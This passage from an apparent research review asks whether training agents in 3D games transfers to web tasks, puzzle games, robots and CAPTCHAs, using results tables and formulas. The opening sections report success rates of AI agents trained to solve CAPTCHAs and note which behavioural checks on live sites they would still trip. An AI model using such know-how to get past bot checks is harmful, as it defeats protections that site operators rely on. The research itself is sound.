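Training on corrected failures was especially useful. In a separate experiment with another 8-billion-parameter version of the model, it raised success on new generated puzzles from 62.9% to 71.9%, and on sliders from 66.4% to 88.3%. The corrections made up a small part of the training data, but they showed the model what to do after a piece had landed in the wrong place.

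The training had mixed effects on ordinary screen work. The smaller Instruct model's score fell from 91.1% to 89.5% on a test of finding a described button or box, and rose from 46.5% to 48.2% on a web-task test. That gain could have come from the ordinary computer-use examples as easily as from the CAPTCHAs. There is little sign that CAPTCHA practice helps or harms form filling much.

These results all concern transfer from one set of CAPTCHAs to another. The agents practised on flat web pages, so the results don't show whether practice in 3D worlds would have helped.

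### A solved puzzle is not the same as access

The collected puzzles came from real websites, but both teams ran them on their own computers. A live site may check much more than the answer. Chen and colleagues point out that some security systems also measure mouse speed, hesitation and cursor acceleration, and can flag a program even when it solves the puzzle correctly. A site may also use information about the browser and the connection. Puzzles can also expire, which puts an agent that computes for a long time between actions at a disadvantage.

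Neither team tried to imitate human behaviour, so an agent that scores 70% might get into a website far less than 70% of the time.

A score also doesn't show what a commercial product will do when it meets a CAPTCHA. Ding and colleagues told each model in its instructions that it was authorised to solve the puzzles, but Gemini 4 Argon still refused repeatedly in a few attempts.

### Spatial puzzles

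As models improved at ordinary CAPTCHAs, some researchers proposed puzzles that test spatial reasoning. In *Spatial CAPTCHA*, Kharlamova, He and colleagues (2025) generated questions about folding shapes, rotating objects and how a scene looks from another position. The best of ten models answered 31.0% correctly, compared with 21.4% for guessing and at least 89.5% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 29.0% on these questions but 55.3% on picture puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA.

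The questions were multiple-choice, so the test required no action and a correct answer could be a guess. In November 2026, Ding and colleagues avoided these problems with 125 tasks that the agent solves by clicking and dragging. Random clicking almost never works. In one task, the agent has to move a sofa around the corner of a corridor, turning it again when it gets stuck.

People solved 94.1% of these tasks. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 65.3%. With more reasoning, Astra's score on one set of the puzzles rose from 67.2% at the lowest setting to 83.2%, so the main result overstates the gap. Astra was also less consistent than people, solving all three versions of a task 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people.

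Training on ordinary CAPTCHAs didn't seem to help with the spatial tasks. The 32-billion-parameter ReCAP model solved 84.2% of the generated puzzles it was trained for, but only 1.6% of the spatial tasks. Ding and colleagues didn't report its base model's score on them, so the training may have helped slightly or not at all.

In the other direction, after fine-tuning on 55,000 demonstrations of spatial puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 1.6% to 33.1% on new versions of the same tasks, from 56.4% to 73.6% on the seven ReCAP types, and from 26.9% to 36.9% on Open CaptchaWorld. Some of this gain could come from general practice at clicking, dragging and submitting, because no comparison model had the same amount of practice on flat puzzles. The researchers also ran the model with different settings before and after training, which could account for part of the difference.

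### Could practice in 3D worlds help?

Transfer from simulated 3D worlds to CAPTCHAs seems possible, at least for some spatial puzzles. Ding and colleagues attributed 57.1% of the three strongest models' failures to misreading the picture and none to clicking in the wrong place. One model, for example, mistook a ball on top of a cylinder for one behind it. An agent that walks around objects sees how they block one another and how their appearance changes with the viewpoint, which is relevant experience for reading such pictures.

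The benefit would probably be uneven, because games give an agent plenty of practice with hidden objects and changing views but hardly any with folding paper or matching a silhouette. The SIMA team still listed complicated 3D scenes among SIMA 2's weaknesses after its game training, so training in a 3D world doesn't guarantee good spatial understanding.

A CAPTCHA that shows a 3D scene may not require much spatial understanding. One CaptchaArena puzzle type shows objects in a rendered 3D scene and asks for one of them, such as the yellow four. The computer-use agent UI-Venus-2-9B solved 93.5% of these puzzles, presumably by recognising the colour and shape, but only 3.5% of Ding and colleagues' tasks.

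None of these studies trained an agent in a 3D world and then tested it on CAPTCHAs, and no other published study appears to have done so. The closest result is transfer in the opposite direction, where the model trained on Ding and colleagues' web puzzles also improved at answering questions about videos of real rooms, from 50.5% to 60.4%.

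## Studies that cross between 3D worlds and screen interfaces

A few researchers have trained an agent on one kind of interface and tested it on another. Success in one direction doesn't establish transfer in the other, and most published tests measure transfer to 3D worlds or robots. The few that measure transfer from games to the web use 2D puzzles, usually written as text.

### Other training data and Minecraft

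ByteDance Seed tested how the mix of training data affected Game-TARS's play in Minecraft. According to *Game-TARS*, the agent succeeded at 42% of tasks before recordings of other games were added. Adding 200 billion tokens of those recordings raised this to 65%. Then adding general multimodal data, such as captioned images and videos, along with records of agents doing other kinds of work, raised it to 72%.

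The rise from 42% to 65% suggests that practice in other games helps in Minecraft. But more data usually means more training, which may explain some of the gain. SIMA 1's comparison controlled for this better because nearly all of its agents trained for the same number of steps.

The last seven points are harder to interpret because ByteDance added agent records and general multimodal data at the same time. The agent records covered programming, research, and tasks in desktop and web applications, so the gain could be a small example of web practice helping in a 3D world. But ByteDance added about ten times as much general multimodal data, which could account for the whole gain.

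Crafting menus are the part of Minecraft most like a web page, and ByteDance scored them separately for two versions of the agent.

| Version | Base model | Training data | Crafting menus | Exploring and handling objects | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Games only | 39.1% | 50.4% | 38.1% |
| Mini | Seed-VL-1.5 | Games, general data and agent records | 55.4% | 72.0% | 66.1% |

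The mini version's 16-point lead in menus fits a stronger model overall better than a special benefit for menus from the web and desktop records. The two versions have different base models, and the mini version's lead was even larger in exploring (22 points) and combat (28 points).

These menus also lack most of what makes a form difficult. The player moves pictures of items between fixed squares, and never has to type into a labelled box or correct a badly formatted date.

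### A computer-use agent in four competitions

Aggarwal and Welleck went from software to 3D, arguing that a physical task becomes ordinary computer use once a program shows the scene on a screen and provides controls. To test this, they entered an agent in four competitions at a computer vision conference in 2026. The agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It had the same instructions and the same set of keyboard and mouse actions throughout, and only the program it operated changed.

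| Competition | Task | What the agent did in the program | Specialised models in the program | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Mark the part of a 3D scan that an action requires, such as a drawer handle | Moved a camera through the scan and clicked on the part | PinPoint3D turned clicks into regions, and VOLT proposed regions | 1st |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that match a description of movement | Chose a frame and clicked on the objects | SAM3 outlined the objects and followed them through the video | 2nd |
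| DialNav | Reach a destination by asking for directions | Typed questions and clicked on numbered exits in a panorama | A guide model knew the destination and gave directions | 3rd |
| VLNVerse | Reach a destination described in words | Moved and turned a camera in a 3D scene | None described | 6th |

In the two best results, specialised models drew all the outlines of objects and regions that judges scored. The agent decided where to click, checked the models' output, and corrected or rejected it. In OpenSUN3D, one of the models had also been fine-tuned on SceneFun3D, the dataset that supplied the competition's tasks.

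On MeViSv2, Aggarwal and Welleck's agent finished above at least one rival that produced better outlines, because it was better at recognising when nothing in the video matched the description (88.9% against 83.3%). This gives some idea of what the agent itself contributed, since recognising this depends on understanding the description and the video, which was the agent's part of the job.

VLNVerse is the best test of movement because the agent steered itself. The agent ended within three metres of the target in 87.3% of attempts, compared with 90.7% for the best other entry. It also followed the reference routes more closely than all but two of the 74 entries. Sixth place here may therefore be stronger evidence than first place in OpenSUN3D that a computer-use agent can get around a 3D scene.

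These results don't measure transfer in the strict sense, because Aggarwal and Welleck had no version of Gemini without the computer-use training to compare. Gemini may have learned to recognise a staircase or a drawer handle from its general training on images and text, well before it learned to operate software.

### Screen controls against text commands

Aggarwal and Welleck also gave the agent text commands for the same operations, so it could, for example, turn the camera without finding a button. They ran both versions on some of the tasks from each competition.

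| Competition | Text commands | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLNVerse | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| DialNav | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| OpenSUN3D | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| MeViSv2-Text | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The agent did only slightly worse using the screen than typing commands, which is what the comparison was meant to show. But this also weakens part of the paper's larger argument, which attributes the competition results to skills that agents already use on software, including precise clicking. Since the agent did nearly as well without a mouse, skill with one probably doesn't explain those results. Both versions had to understand the pictures and plan a search, and a model could learn to do that without using a computer.

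In a smaller experiment, Aggarwal and Welleck trained Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary vision-language model, on 1,000 demonstrations to control two simulated robot arms by writing their movements as text. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, close to the 59% of a model designed for robots. This shows that one kind of model can learn both jobs, but not that one job helps with the other, because the model had practised the robot tasks.

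### From desktop games to robots

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, came closer to testing transfer out of games, though they tested robots rather than web pages. They recorded 335 hours of people playing 31 games. They then pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 259 hours of human play and more than 1,000 hours of online gameplay videos, for which another model inferred the players' key presses and mouse movements. After further training on robot tasks, the model succeeded at 96.6% of manipulation tasks in LIBERO and 83.3% of a set of navigation tasks. They report that the game pretraining consistently improved performance.

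This gives some support to the idea that mouse and keyboard practice can be useful elsewhere. But the experiments with missing instructions showed that models can do well on LIBERO while barely using the text, so the 96.6% is mainly evidence about movement rather than following instructions.

The recording software can also capture web browsing and office work. Choi and colleagues chose games partly because gameplay reveals little private information. Privacy concerns make it harder to collect recordings of people filling in forms.

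### A web browser agent plays games

Testing a web agent on games can also show which skills fail to carry over. *Can Agent Conquer Web?* (Zhang, Li and Cui, 2025) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, ten times in each of four two-dimensional games.

| Game | Measure | Atlas | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Time to solve | 2 min 28 s | 10 to 12 min |
| 2048 | Score | 2,242 | 3,463 |
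| T-Rex Runner | Score | 45.5 | 388.9 |
| Flappy Bird | Pipes passed | 0 | 2.9 |

Atlas solved every Sudoku correctly. In T-Rex Runner, where a dinosaur has to jump over cacti, it failed at the first obstacle in nine of ten runs because it consistently jumped too late. The game kept running while Atlas computed, so these failures mostly show that Atlas was slow.

Slowness can't explain Atlas's poor play in 2048, where the tiles move only when the player makes a move. Atlas repeated "up, right, down, left" about ten times, paused, and then made random moves until it got stuck. It had worked out the controls but apparently had no strategy.

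The researchers also tried a hint in Stein.world, a 2D role-playing game. When told only to play until it got stuck, Atlas spent more than 20 minutes trying to leave the first room and gave up. A second prompt named the movement keys, explained how to interact with characters, and stated the first task, talking to a cleaning lady. With this prompt, Atlas left the room within eight minutes and completed the task after about 15.

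That looks like a large effect from two or three sentences, but it comes from a case study, not repeated trials. The new prompt also combined a hint with an instruction. Atlas had already discovered the movement keys in its first attempt, although it kept going back to mouse clicks, so the instruction about what to do may have helped more than the hint about how to do it.

The test used the October 2025 release of Atlas. Newer models play browser games far better, as the later GameWorld scores show.

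### From puzzle games to a shopping site

The most direct evidence that game training can help on the web comes from a simulated online shop. In *WebShop* (2022), an agent receives a description of a product, searches for it, and chooses among the results and options. It acts through "search" and "choose" commands, so it doesn't have to aim a mouse or type into the right box.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on small versions of two puzzles, then tested it on WebShop. The puzzles were Sokoban on a six-by-six board, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and Tetris on a four-by-four board. In *CAST* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and trained separate copies on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way. The table averages their results over the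 three games.

| Training | WebShop before | WebShop after |
|---|---|---|
| *lmgame-Bench*, Sokoban | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| *lmgame-Bench*, Tetris | 7.0% | 13.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, four existing training methods | 18.8% | 16.6% to 17.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, their own method | 18.8% | 22.7% |

Each row compares the same model before and after game training. That training contained no web tasks, so the gains are transfer in the strict sense. In the third row, however, the same kind of practice slightly hurt performance.

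What separated the last two rows was how the model received credit for its moves. The existing methods relied mainly on whether the game ended in a win. Wang and colleagues added a score for each move from a program that could solve the puzzle:

$$\text{credit} = N(\text{before the move}) - N(\text{after the move})$$

Here $N$ is the smallest number of moves still needed to win. If a Sokoban board needs 12 more moves, a push that leaves 11 earns 1 point, and a wasted move earns 0. Pushing a box into a corner where it can never reach a target makes the puzzle unsolvable and loses 12 points. The researchers then shrank the extreme values so that a few very bad moves wouldn't dominate the training.

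The model trained this way may have learned to consider whether each step brings it closer to the goal, which would also be useful in an online shop. *CARL* (2026) gives some support for this. It trained a model to respect constraints in a block-stacking puzzle, and that model then did better on WebShop than both its base model and a version with ordinary fine-tuning.

The large gain in *lmgame-Bench* may come from learning the basic routine of reading a result, acting and continuing over many turns, which any multi-turn game could teach. Its model started at only 7.0%, so it may have had trouble with this routine. The newer model started at 18.8% and had less of it to learn.

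All these agents were still poor at shopping tasks. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), agents trained directly on WebShop succeeded in roughly 51% to 74% of tasks. The base models may differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that developers who want a good shopping agent should train it on shopping tasks.

The benefits also did not extend to every task. In *lmgame-Bench*, training on games barely changed scores in school mathematics, and the score on BIRD, a coding test, fell from 25.0% to 17.5% after training on Sokoban.

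The main limitation for the claim about 3D worlds is that none of these games is 3D. The models read the boards as text and never had to find anything in a picture. If the gains came from planning and persistence, a 3D game might teach them too, but so might a much simpler puzzle.

### Games and web tasks in one agent

ByteDance Seed's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that learned both web tasks and browser games. The team started from one fine-tuned model and ran separate reinforcement learning for searching the web, for operating websites and for playing games. It then combined the resulting models by averaging their weights:

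$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha_1\theta_{\text{search}} + \alpha_2\theta_{\text{websites}} + \alpha_3\theta_{\text{games}} + \dots$$

The $\alpha$ values add up to 1 and set how much each model counts. This works only because the models share a starting point and stay fairly similar.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 83.7% to 88.2% on Online-Mind2Web, a test on real websites, and from 44% to 60% of the human score on 15 small games. The agent practised on both websites and games, and its practice on websites is a much simpler explanation for the higher web score than transfer from the games. The team didn't report the web score of a version trained without the games.

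The merged model performed almost as well as the best specialist in each area it needed. Its failure to beat the web specialist is weak evidence that game training did not greatly improve web skills, because averaging could also have diluted a benefit. Most of the 15 games are also flat puzzles, such as 2048 and Snake-solver, rather than 3D worlds.

A different experiment in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* did find transfer between interfaces. The team trained one model to look up information both through the screen alone and through the screen with added software tools. This model did better with the screen alone than a model trained only that way, despite having half as much practice at it. The task was the same in both cases, though, whereas a game and a form differ in both task and controls.

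### Robot arms, indoor scans and phone screens

In *OmniActor*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the closest controlled evidence on how 3D training data affects performance on screen tasks. They trained versions of Qwen2-VL either on screen tasks alone or on screen tasks plus recordings of a simulated robot arm, then tested them on phone apps.

A model like this processes the image and instruction through a stack of layers, the last of which are nearest the action. Yang and colleagues varied which layers the two kinds of data shared. AndroidControl has an easier version that describes each step and a harder version that states only the overall goal.

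| Training | AndroidControl, easier | AndroidControl, harder | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen data only | 89.4% | 73.8% | 63.0% |
| Both, all layers shared | 85.3% | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| Both, layers almost entirely separate | 86.3% | 75.4% | 63.9% |
| Both, first eight layers shared | 86.4% | 77.5% | 66.0% |

Simply mixing in the robot data lowered the score on the harder AndroidControl test by nine points. Some of the drop may be due to the proportions, since robot examples outnumbered screen examples by about five to one. When the two kinds of task shared only the early layers, the score instead rose by almost four points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of task draw on similar understanding of images and instructions but need different processing to produce actions.

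That explanation is sensible, but the evidence for the gain is weaker than the evidence for the harm. In the third row, the robot data could hardly affect the layers used for phone tasks, yet the phone scores still differ from the first row's by one to three points, so differences of that size can arise without any transfer. Sharing the early layers gave scores about two points higher than the third row's on the two harder tests, which is within that range.

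Yang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of data changed the early layers more similarly than the late layers. But both models started from the same base, so some similarity was likely whatever they were trained on.

Luo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *NaviMaster*, dealt with the difference in actions by rewriting them. They trained one model by reinforcement learning on phone apps and on simulated walks through scanned buildings. In the buildings, they replaced "move forward" with "move to" a point in the picture, which has the same form as a click. Turning the camera took the place of scrolling. To find the point, they projected the next position on the route onto the image:

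$$x = \frac{W}{2} + f\,\frac{u}{w}, \qquad y = \frac{H}{2} + f\,\frac{v}{w}$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height, $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are how far the next position is to the right, down and ahead. For example, if the image is 800 by 600 pixels, the focal length is 400, and the next position is 1 metre to the right, 1.5 metres down and 4 metres ahead, the action becomes "move to (500, 450)". If the point falls outside the image, the agent has to turn first.

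*NaviMaster* reports better results than earlier agents on both phone and 3D tasks, and its tests with parts of the method removed supported mixing the data. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) had also found that training on several domains was important when building one model for robots, games and screen control.

These studies make transfer from 3D to screens more plausible than the puzzle-game studies do, because the agents work from images. But controlling a robot arm at a table and walking through an empty building lack much of what a 3D game involves, and the phone tests don't measure performance on web forms or CAPTCHAs.

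### Reasons to expect transfer

Game training could help agents on the web because games and web pages share an interface. An agent that has spent thousands of hours turning screenshots into mouse and keyboard actions shouldn't have to relearn that skill. However, current base models often have it already, which limits how much game training can add. Gemini could hardly play SIMA 2's games without game training, so it had a lot to gain from practice with the controls. The same practice has less to add on a web page, where a similar model can already click and type.

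Visual search may also transfer. Finding a campfire and finding the "Postcode" box both require matching a description to part of an image, and the *OmniActor* results are consistent with the two tasks partly sharing this skill. But a campfire may be hidden behind a hill, while the postcode box is usually in plain view among boxes that look the same, so the agent has to read the labels to tell them apart. Many 3D games offer little practice at reading labels outside their menus.

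The case for learning from feedback seems better supported. In games, actions often fail, and the player must notice and try something else. Trained web agents often improve by persisting in the same way, and corrected failures were especially useful in training CAPTCHA solvers. The gains on WebShop also suggest that practice at multi-step games can help with a web task. But this argument applies equally to flat games, so it gives little reason to choose 3D ones.

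### Reasons to doubt it

An agent that has learned to act several times a second in a fast game might act too quickly on a web form, where it should check its work before clicking "Submit". The harness can reduce this risk by making the agent stop and take a new screenshot, and an agent such as Game-TARS can learn to reason only at important moments. Speed is probably a bigger problem for agents that move from forms to fast games, as it was for Atlas in T-Rex Runner.

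Pointing is a more specific obstacle, because an agent used to turning a camera with relative movements may miss a small box that requires an exact position. *NaviMaster* shows that 3D movement can be rewritten as pointing, and game menus already use an ordinary cursor. But agents trained on recordings of commercial games mostly learn the players' real mouse movements, so they may not benefit from *NaviMaster*'s approach.

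Web pages also have conventions that 3D games don't teach. An asterisk often marks a required field, "Save draft" doesn't submit anything, and a greyed-out button may mean that an earlier answer is missing. The base model probably knows these conventions from pretraining. If so, game training doesn't need to teach the agent about the web, but it does need to avoid damaging what the agent already knows.

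Training on games can weaken a model's other abilities, as it did with SIMA 2's reasoning. ByteDance found that training Game-TARS in separate stages hurt its final performance, so it mixed all the data together instead. Giving different tasks separate layers can also help, but the tasks then share fewer layers through which learning one could improve another.

A small gain in persistence or recovery from mistakes seems more likely than a large gain in form filling. For a base model that already uses the web well, a small loss seems about as likely as a small gain.

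### The experiment that would decide

A proper test would compare three versions of one base model: one with no further training, one trained on 3D games, and one trained on an equal amount of non-3D data. All three would attempt the same unseen forms and CAPTCHAs, using the same harness.

The versions have to be equal in the number of training steps and actions as well as the amount of data. What the experiment can show also depends on the material used for the third version. Recordings of people using ordinary software would be a demanding comparison. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) pretrained a model on videos of computer use, and after further training the model completed 15.8% of desktop tasks on OSWorld-Verified, which the paper describes as an improvement. Comparing 3D games with such videos would show which is the better training material. But even if the games produced worse results, they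 might still have taught the model something useful.

A comparison with 2D games that use the same keyboard and mouse controls would better isolate the effect of 3D. Researchers would need to remove any web pages from both sets of recordings. They should also match the time spent in menus, because otherwise a 3D game with a large inventory could improve form filling through its 2D menus.

Suppose the results for forms were as follows. The numbers are invented.

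| Version | Forms completed |
|---|---|
| Base model | 30% |
| After training on 3D games | 36% |
| After equal training on non-3D data | 35% |

Without the last row, a developer could announce that 3D games had raised performance by six points, or a fifth. The last row changes the interpretation:

$$\text{gain from 3D games} = 36 - 30 = 6 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{gain specific to 3D} = 36 - 35 = 1 \text{ point}$$

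The other data would also have produced five of the six points. Those five might come from practice at acting over many steps, or just from practice at answering in the right format.

The remaining one-point difference could easily be chance. With 1,000 independent forms per version, the 95% interval for the six-point gain runs from about 2 to 10 points, but the interval for the one-point difference runs from about −3 to 5. Detecting a true one-point difference reliably would take roughly 36,000 forms per version. Testing every version on the same forms would reduce that number, because some forms are hard for all versions. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, since two runs on the same data can easily differ by a point.

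The six-point gain would be good evidence for 3D games if the non-3D version had scored 30%. If that version had scored 42%, the games would still have helped, but developers would get better results by using their computing budget on the non-3D version.

Each version should also attempt the tasks with and without a hint. A form's hint might be to wait for the address lookup to finish before pressing "Next". In the runs without it, a text of the same length with no useful information would control for the longer prompt. Suppose the hint raised the 3D version from 36% to 46% and the non-3D version from 35% to 40%. The 3D version would then have gained five points more from the hint:

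$$(46 - 36) - (40 - 35) = 5 \text{ points}$$

That would suggest that 3D training had improved the agent's ability to use a hint but had hardly improved its form filling without one. A comparison without hints would not show this improvement.

Researchers should score each type of CAPTCHA separately. A generated collection such as CaptchaArena would provide enough puzzles, and researchers could add spatial ones. If 3D training raised scores only on puzzles about hidden objects and changing viewpoints, the agent probably learned something about space. If scores on distorted text rose just as much, the more likely cause would be general practice at finishing and submitting an answer.
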